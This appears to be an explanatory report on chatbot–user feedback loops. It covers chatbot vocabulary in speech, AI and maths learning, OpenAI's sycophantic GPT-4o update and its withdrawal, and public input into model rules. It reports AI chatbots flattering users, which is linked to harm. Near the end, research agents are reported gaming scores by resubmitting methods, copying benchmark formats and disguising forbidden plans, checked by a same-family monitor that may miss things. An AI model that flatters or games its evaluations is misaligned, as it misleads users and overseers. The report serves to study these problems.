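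The model may also have improved at other things. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 400 are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model eliminates those complaints, the same 50 conversations rise from 5% of the total to more than 8%. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems. Anthropic says that sycophancy declined from one generation of its models to the next, which makes it less likely that growing flattery explains the whole trend. The study can't separate these causes.

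### Words that spread from chatbots into speech

Early ChatGPT models used certain words, such as "delve", "showcase" and "meticulous", much more often than people did. A rise in these words in people's writing is weak evidence that people have adopted them, because the writers may have pasted text from a chatbot. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues therefore studied speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). The enlarged 2026 version of their study covers 824,634 podcast episodes, totaling 737,083 hours, that a program had classified as unscripted.

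For each word, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words that had closely tracked that word's use before ChatGPT came out. They used only words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, so the mix's use after the release estimates how often people would have said the original word without ChatGPT.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than predicted from its control. The increase was about 30% in business and education podcasts, though the education figure was not quite statistically significant, and sports podcasts showed no increase. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release.

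*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in conference talks. It compared more than 30,000 machine learning papers with 1,000 presentations, and words such as "significant" had become more common in both. Speakers may have written their talks with a chatbot's help, so the podcasts are better evidence that people had adopted the words in their own speech.

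Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice. The effect was about as large as the effect people have on each other in conversation, but the experiment didn't test whether it lasted beyond the session.

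Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, and by early 2026 it was 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts. By then the word had become known as a sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models used it less than people did. This is damping feedback, and both the speakers and the company seem to have contributed to it. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their predicted levels, perhaps because fewer people recognise them as chatbot words.

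Using "showcase" more often does little harm, but fresh human text can anchor later models only if earlier models haven't changed the people who write it. Human speech has picked up a little of the models' vocabulary, but most of its vocabulary still seems independent of them. Yakura and colleagues tracked 3,535 words and found that the average change across all of them was close to zero. The words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer either. Given this evidence, their claim that human language is no longer an independent anchor seems too strong.

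### Word problems and graph problems

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues from the University of California, Irvine and the publisher McGraw Hill looked for effects on skill. They used records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an online maths learning platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen. A change that made students faster at maths in general should affect both kinds of problem.

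Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The drop was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5, where children probably have less freedom to use AI. On a separate college placement test, students also got through word problems faster, but only when unsupervised, which is hard to explain without AI.

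To find out whether students were learning less, the researchers used extra questions that the placement test assigns at random. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% when students were supervised and rose by 85% when they weren't. A student who would once have got 60% of the word problems right would now get about 53% with a supervisor in the room and about 74% without one.

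Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI explains both results. AI very probably caused the unsupervised rise, but the supervised fall could have a separate cause. For example, if students' reading had got worse, they would do worse on word problems than on graphs. The records for these questions begin only in 2020, and the supervised fall is estimated from 6,698 answers, so its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The practice times and test results also come from different students, and nobody observed who used AI.

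The ALEKS study cites a randomised trial that makes its interpretation more believable. In the trial, by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved performance by 48% during practice but lowered scores by 17% in a later exam without it. Four of the ALEKS study's five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there, although it isn't obvious how the company gains from finding that students learn less.

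ALEKS also estimates what a student knows from his answers. If a chatbot supplied those answers, the platform may overestimate what he knows and move him on to harder problems, which gives him more reason to ask the chatbot again. This loop doesn't require retraining, only a system that adapts to answers regardless of where they came from.

### The missing record

None of these records trace a change in the same people's feedback through to a later model. WildChat's conversations cover several versions of GPT, but OpenAI may never have trained on those conversations. Qiu and colleagues assume that WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general. Sharma and colleagues had people's ratings but examined each conversation separately, so they can't tell whether someone who has used Claude for a year rates answers differently from when they started. Companies may well train models on podcast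 transcripts, but nobody has traced speakers' use of "delve" into a later model.

A chatbot company could create the missing record by asking users, with their permission, to rate the same set of answers in their first week and again a year later, and asking people who don't use chatbots to rate them a year apart too. It could then train one copy of a model on the users' early ratings and another on their late ones. If users' ratings had shifted towards flattery more than the other group's, and the second copy flattered more than the first, the company would have traced the chatbot's influence on its users and, through their ratings, on a model. Outside researchers could collect the ratings themselves, but they would need the company's help to repeat its training.

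## How OpenAI corrected GPT-4o and how users responded

The history of GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users until August 2025, is the closest thing to that missing record. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' reactions, some users grew deeply attached to it, and OpenAI changed later models because those users complained. The case shows the feedback loop, although nobody compared the same people's ratings over time.

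### The update of April 2025

OpenAI trains each update of its chatbot with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The relative weights of these signals shape the chatbot's behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

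The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly.

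An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores frank answers 10 points higher than flattering ones, and two changes each cut that lead by 6. With either change alone, frank answers still score 4 points higher. With both, flattering answers score 2 points higher, so training makes the model more flattering even though the main signal still favours frankness.

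OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days earlier, was vaguer, and a critic in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called it "paper thin". In it, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That remedy is also risky, because in Carroll and colleagues' model a longer time horizon can reward a system for making people easier to please. Users who had fallen in love with GPT-4o would presumably have reported high long-term satisfaction.

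### Good scores and a bad feeling

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results with those for the current version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users preferred this version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

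OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec already discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. That left it to the expert testers to notice sycophancy. They chat with each new model to get a feel for it, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off.

OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team's discussion took place outside the formal testing.

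OpenAI needed a better test if nobody there recognised the problem. If a team recognised it but was overruled, a better test would help only if a bad result could stop a release. OpenAI concedes that it chose to trust the good metrics over its testers' doubts.

### Four days to withdraw it

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon posted examples of its flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live. ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to Mint's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a republished Wall Street Journal report.

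By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. This took about 24 hours, so the correction was complete around 29 April, four days after the release.

Oddly, users liked the update in the A/B test but ridiculed it in public. People who post about ChatGPT may not be typical users, but they also saw different evidence. A user who rates an answer in private sees only praise for his own idea, and he may well think he deserves it. People who read strangers' screenshots can see that ChatGPT is praising everybody, including people who are joking, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't include that comparison.

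The rollback also didn't get rid of the flattery, because the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this when he wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a gradual increase in flattery, even if it would reveal a sudden one.

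OpenAI had received warnings in March. Altman and other executives got emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. In the same month, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, although this may be because troubled people use it more. The researchers suggested nudging people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and that OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later.

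### Removal and return in August

OpenAI took a more direct approach with GPT-5, which it launched on 7 August 2025. During training, it used a score for sycophancy in the model's answers as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5. Training a model on a measure can improve the measure more than the behaviour, so the results from early A/B tests in real conversations are more persuasive. In those tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

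On the same day, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). GPT-5 came with a router, a program that chooses which variant of the model answers each question. Altman had promoted it as a fix for a confusing menu of models, but many users resented losing control over which model they used (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*).

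People protested for several reasons. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a paying customer who used different models for writing, research and logic, and was angry that OpenAI had deleted "a workflow of 8 models overnight". Others had lost a companion. One wrote that it "feels like someone died", and another was scared to talk to GPT-5 because it felt like cheating on GPT-4o.

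OpenAI reversed its decision to remove GPT-4o almost immediately. On 8 August, Altman promised on Reddit to bring the model back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it. In The Verge's *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the removal "a miss" and said he was surprised by how attached people were. He added that OpenAI was working to bring GPT-4o's warmth to GPT-5.

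### How attachment became a demand

The protests also changed what OpenAI was trying to build. OpenAI (2026) said in January that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had "directly shaped" the later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

It is hard to know how much of this demand GPT-4o created. People wanted sympathetic listeners long before chatbots existed, and lonely people may have chosen GPT-4o because it suited them. But people could miss its particular voice only after using it, so the product created at least that part of the demand. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a researcher at Syracuse University who found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of #Keep4o campaign posts. Many of the other campaigners may just have wanted to keep a tool they were used to.

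The users attached to GPT-4o were few but vocal. When Altman took questions on a livestream in late October 2025, questions about GPT-4o dominated. The loudest complaints had been about too much flattery in April and too little warmth in August. They probably came from mostly different people, and a company that responds to whoever is complaining at the time can easily alternate between satisfying one group and the other.

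Commercial pressure also favoured warmth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The flattering April version had also done well on return visits. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company tracks whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits often do show this, but people also return to things they depend on.

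A chatbot can be warmer without being more sycophantic, just as a kind doctor can still give bad news. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattering advice had much the same effect in a warm tone as in a machine-like one, which suggests that warmth and sycophancy can be separated. OpenAI is relying on that separation when it lets users turn up the warmth.

### The users' case and the developer's case

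Some users believed that GPT-4o had helped them a great deal. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt, helped him manage chronic pain and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said it had made her more confident and comfortable. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a clinical psychologist who says that socially ostracised or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot.

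These users had no vote on the removal, and in August they had no warning. OpenAI had encouraged people to rely on the model by training it to please them, so it arguably owed them an easier transition. Willison reports a similar point from the academic Casey Fiesler, who thought chatbots should be more careful with life advice, but that withdrawing such advice without warning could hurt people who already relied on it.

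OpenAI justified removing the model by saying that some people depended on it in ways that harmed them. Altman said in October that some users loved GPT-4o while it caused others harm "that they really didn't want". According to Mint, officials said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. By February 2026 a California judge had decided to combine 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died.

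These stories don't show whether GPT-4o did more good than harm. A victims' support group says that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it has compiled involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model for about a year, so it would appear in most cases even if it were no more dangerous than the others. Estrella can't know whether a less flattering model would have helped him as much that night.

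Users' love for the model is also weak evidence that it was good for them, because OpenAI had trained it on what users preferred. They still suffered a loss when it disappeared, and a company can take that loss seriously without basing the next model's behavior on it.

### The retirement in 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Many users probably didn't consider 15 days much notice. The company said that the improvements users had asked for were now in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

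This figure probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o, because only paying users could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts 0.1% of ChatGPT's users at about 100,000 people, and Mint puts it at possibly hundreds of thousands. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including one that demanded Altman's retirement instead of GPT-4o's.

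This time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. Some users tried to rebuild their companion through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers connect their own software to its models and still offered GPT-4o. Those who switched to GPT-5.1 soon had to switch again, because OpenAI retired that model on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### What OpenAI changed

After the April update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results looked good. The second promise addresses the decision that went wrong. OpenAI also said it would explore ways to gather "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour, and it later held public consultations on its rules.

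In September, OpenAI announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, reported that the company had added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. The company also revised the Model Spec to make clear that a model should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress.

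OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Like the gullible users Williams and colleagues simulated, they are too small a share of users to show up in an average, which is a good reason to test for reliance separately.

OpenAI used automated tests to score GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance. The October version was scored as following the company's guidelines 97% of the time, up from 50% for the August version. These scores exaggerate the improvement if OpenAI picked the conversations because the earlier model had handled them badly. Clinicians who compared answers to such conversations judged that the October version gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71%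 to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they reviewed, so the right answer was often unclear.

Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab that worked on the earlier study found that GPT-5 still responded poorly when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

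OpenAI has since replaced the models behind all these figures. Its legal disputes have grown, and by October 2026 eight US states were suing the company over ChatGPT's safety, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026).

### Who noticed and who could act

OpenAI made all the corrections in the table, although other people noticed several of the problems first.

| Problem | Who noticed | Time to correct it | What pushed back |
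|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in the April update | Expert testers before release, then users | Four days after release | Good A/B results |
| Flattery in the March version | Users, and then Altman | Over three months after the April rollback, when GPT-5 became the default | Gains in maths, science and coding |
| Poor outcomes among heavy users | OpenAI and MIT researchers, by March 2025 | Months until break reminders appeared | Colleagues' doubts about the study |
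| Removal of GPT-4o without notice | Users, on 7 August 2025 | A promise the next day, and full return for paying users in five days | The plan to replace the menu of models |
| Harm linked to GPT-4o | Families, doctors and reporters | Removed on 7 August 2025, restored, then removed on 13 February 2026 | Attached users |

Users could complain, cancel their subscriptions or sue, but only OpenAI could change the model. The company acted fastest when many people complained in public about something that had just changed. The heavy users in the MIT study weren't complaining, and many of them may have been happy with ChatGPT. The last row also differs because attached users resisted the correction. By August 2025, the model had influenced some of the people whose feedback was supposed to help correct it.

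### How far to trust the account

Most of what is known about the April update's training comes from OpenAI, which had a reputation to protect and, later, lawsuits to defend against. Its employees gave reporters a less flattering account of the decision to release the update, but some spoke anonymously and others with the company's approval. The Wall Street Journal disclosed that its owner has a licensing deal with OpenAI.

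The claim that users' ratings weakened the main reward signal is plausible, and the employees' accounts support it, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. To test it, the company could retrain the update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and see whether the flattery disappears. OpenAI's statement that feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 doesn't show how much warmer the feedback made them, or whether the people who asked for warmth had wanted less of it before they used GPT-4o.

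The case is also unusual because the April flattery was sudden and often funny, which made it easy to spot and share. If the same change had arrived in small steps over two years, users would not have all noticed it in a single weekend, and many might have come to see it as normal politeness.

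## Trials of public input into the rules for AI

Users who complained about GPT-4o could react only to what OpenAI had already released. Developers have also tried asking the public beforehand what a chatbot's written rules should say. The two best-known sets of rules are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Company staff write both documents, with some input from the public and from AI models.

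### From a written rule to behaviour

Developers mostly use these documents to produce training material. Suppose a rule tells the chatbot not to flatter people. The developer can have one model write several reviews of the letter-writer's job application, have another model rank them against the rule, and train the chatbot to write more like the highest-ranked ones. The developer can also have a model write sample conversations that follow the rule, and train the chatbot on those. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution in both ways, and Anthropic says Claude itself constructs some of the training data.

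In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new constitution*). Anthropic published the full constitution in January 2026. Earlier versions gave the model simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, while the new one explains the reasons behind them (Nolan, 2026). Reasons may help a model handle cases that no rule anticipated, but outsiders can more easily check whether a chatbot has broken a specific rule.

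The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override its hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb, but users who ask the chatbot to make fun of them can override a default against abuse. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it aims to write rules up to three months ahead of what its models do. It also admits that training can teach a model to break the rules, as happened with the flattering GPT-4o update. Better rules therefore help only if training gets models to follow them. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released a set of tests in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* to measure how well models do so.

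### Who writes the rules now

Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from research, product, legal and other departments approve the final text. Dozens of people have written parts of the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026. Most revisions respond to public complaints, problems that staff find in testing, changes in safety policy or new products.

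Anthropic's constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), has two lead authors, Askell and Joe Carlsmith. Its title page also lists "several Claude models" as authors, and the acknowledgements include external reviewers. Outsiders can criticise either document, but the companies decide what goes into it.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an early trial of public input in 2023. They asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Participants used Polis, a website where people post short statements and vote on each other's. The researchers turned the results into a constitution and fine-tuned a language model to follow it.

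The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a model trained on a developer's principles, and it did about as well on other tasks. So publicly written rules need not make a model worse. But the trial had little effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company said it had taken one principle for Claude 3, on respect for disability rights, from this research.

### OpenAI's consultation

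OpenAI was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people by February 2025, and in August it published the results of a larger exercise in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. Without reading the Model Spec, they ranked four AI-written answers to each prompt and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a model called the Model Spec Ranker rank the same answers according to the Spec.

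People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is harder to interpret than it looks because it measures agreement between people and an AI model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI had previously trained that model on data about human preferences, and it concedes that this probably affects how the model reads the rules. If the model would agree with people 75% of the time without the Spec, for example, the Spec would account for only 5 percentage points of the agreement. OpenAI could measure the Spec's effect by running the model with no Spec, or with one whose rules are reversed.

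AI also helped to turn the rankings into new rules. In one procedure, a model looked for disagreements between people and the ranker, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, but the automated procedure missed, that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The participants never saw the final proposals, so OpenAI doesn't know whether they would have recognised the proposals as their own.

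OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarize the results and describe the same change that OpenAI adopted and the same two proposals that it turned down for now.

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the chatbot may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | The old wording was open to interpretation |
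| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and safeguards |

The September 2025 revision of the Spec included several improvements based on the consultation. In October, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults, which Fortune (2025) reported as a move to "treat adult users like adults". Many participants had wanted this, but the announcement doesn't show that the consultation persuaded him, because OpenAI already favoured allowing erotica in principle and its competitors offered something similar.

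OpenAI had a good reason to be cautious about tailored political content. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a single persuasive message to one voter looks harmless. They had no reason to think about a million such messages, each tailored to its reader. They also judged erotica without considering emotional reliance. But a company could use the same reasoning to reject almost any public request, since it could always point to risks that the survey left out. It would be fairer to explain those risks to the participants and ask them again.

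### Asking for reasons as well as rankings

The same participants had also said what they wanted from an answer. For each prompt, they rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and rate their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts. Developers can use them to see why people preferred an answer, which they can't learn from a thumbs-up alone.

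Somebody still has to combine them into a score. In the full version of the data, each criterion that an answer meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rated 5 contributes 5 × 2 = 10. Participants never saw the criteria that others wrote, so each written criterion has only one rating, from the person who wrote it. If that rating is 10, the criterion also contributes 10, so one person with a strong view counts as much as 16 people with moderate views. A different exponent would change this balance, and no survey result can show which balance is right.

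The short version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, which removes open disagreement. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, some participants wanted arguments on both sides, and others wanted a clear, one-sided stance. Both criteria had positive average ratings, but the short version kept only the first. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views in the group.

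They tested the criteria on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the group's average ordering about 75% of the time. The scores therefore predict a group's preferences fairly well, but any one member's only weakly.

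### The Habermas Machine

In all these trials, participants gave their views separately and researchers combined them afterwards. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) instead had an AI system help people reach a joint position. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate.

People in the UK, in groups of about five, each privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's view. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these predicted rankings as votes to pick a winner. The members then rated and criticised the winning statement, and the system wrote a revised version. Across the experiments, the 5,734 participants preferred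 the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points.

People could have converged because they learned something from one another, or because the AI steered them. Several measurements in the study help to tell these apart:

- Participants reported their own position on the question as well as rating the statement. A bland statement that everyone could sign would raise the ratings, but it wouldn't by itself move people's positions.
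- Groups did not converge when members simply read one another's opinions. Merely hearing other views therefore can't explain the result, and something about the AI's statements or the chance to criticise them must have mattered.
- Support for the majority's position grew, which could mean that the minority gave in to what looked like the official view of the group. On the other hand, the revised statements took up the minority's criticisms.
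- On some questions, different groups moved in the same direction, as they would if the AI had a political slant. The researchers found that its biases did not easily explain these shifts.

The evidence suggests that people weren't crudely steered, but it doesn't show that they learned. The questions had no agreed right answers, so nobody could check whether people had moved closer to the truth. Researchers could test for steering by giving some groups a statement slanted towards the minority. If people moved just as far towards that statement, they were probably following the text rather than the arguments. To test for learning, researchers could ask members to explain the other side's reasons before and after the discussion. Members who learned from it should get better at this, even if they haven't changed their minds.

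The set-up resembles Qiu and colleagues' simulation, because members heard one another only through an AI. Unlike in the simulation, members could object to the summary and see a new one. But the system chose drafts by how much it predicted members would approve of them, so it was also optimising for their endorsement.

### AI systems that help set and apply their own rules

AI models now take part in nearly every stage of specification. They comment on drafts, write training examples, rank answers and propose new rules. Claude models are named as authors of the constitution, but that doesn't show how much they changed it. Relying on their approval also raises the same problem as asking long-term users to judge a chatbot. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.5 on an earlier draft, and if a model trained on one draft approves of the next, that may only show that the first training worked. The model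 could still usefully point out that two passages contradict each other, because people can check that for themselves.

AI models can also do the research that makes other models follow the rules. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked in parallel on one fault at a time, for up to 48 hours per fault. The ten faults included sycophancy, deception and revealing private information. The agents read earlier research, invented a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, checked the score and started again.

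The score came from three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for each fault. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated

fraction of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 60 to 80 out of 100 had closed half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which multiplies them and takes the root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. This kept agents from neglecting one test to do well on another. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

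For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

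In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. On an automated audit of the same ten faults, its best attempt scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the result is weak evidence about faults the audit didn't cover.

An AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, which one described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true number may be higher because the monitor and the agents were all Opus 4.8, so the monitor could share the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that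 these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

People made most of the judgements before the agents started. They chose the ten faults, defined each one, selected the benchmarks and decided how much loss of ability to tolerate. Those choices matter for the feedback loop because none of the ten faults is a change in the user. For example, the study defines sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. A chatbot could pass every test of that and still, over a year, teach people to expect praise. Because the agents are so good at raising scores, it is more important that people choose the right things to score, and public consultations could help with that choice.

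### Does public input stabilise the loop?

Consulting a thousand people in 19 countries will reveal problems that a few hundred employees in California miss. Averaging their answers also removes much of the random inconsistency that researchers found in people's choices about kidney patients. If 1,000 people each independently depart from their usual answer a fifth of the time, chance will typically move the group's result by only about one percentage point.

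Averaging people's answers does not remove a change they share. If months of chatbot use have made most participants five points keener on flattery, surveying a million people instead of a thousand will only measure the raised average more precisely. OpenAI's participants answered in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT came out. Some may also have asked a chatbot for an answer or had it write their reasons for them.

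Public input can even strengthen the loop. Many participants wanted more tailored political content, which would probably have given ChatGPT more influence over its users' opinions. In this case, OpenAI damped the loop by refusing to allow it.

The timing of consultation also matters. A company that consults the public once and trains on the answers for years is using what Carroll and colleagues call initial reward, and may lock in the mistakes of 2025. Consulting every year and always following the latest answers is closer to real-time reward, which can favour systems that make people easier to please. Repeated consultation is therefore a remedy only if someone compares the rounds and asks why the answers changed.

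As with chatbot ratings, checking whether chatbots have changed people's views means putting the same questions to the same panel of users and non-users each time. Suppose that over three years, support for letting chatbots make medical appointments without asking rises from 40% to 55% among users, and from 40% to 48% among non-users. Something other than personal use, such as news coverage, probably accounts for about 8 points of the users' rise. The remaining 7 points are a reason to look at what the chatbots have been doing. OpenAI nearly had such a panel when 685 participants returned for its second study, but they ranked new answers, so the study couldn't show whether their views had changed.

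People who use no AI are useful as a comparison group, but they would make a poor jury on the rules for AI. They may be older or more suspicious of technology, and they know less about what chatbots do well. AI also influences them indirectly, and they will become harder to find as it spreads. A panel could instead pay a random half of its members to give up chatbots for a few weeks before each round, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT users. Those members would then answer without a chatbot's help, but any lasting influence from their earlier use would remain.

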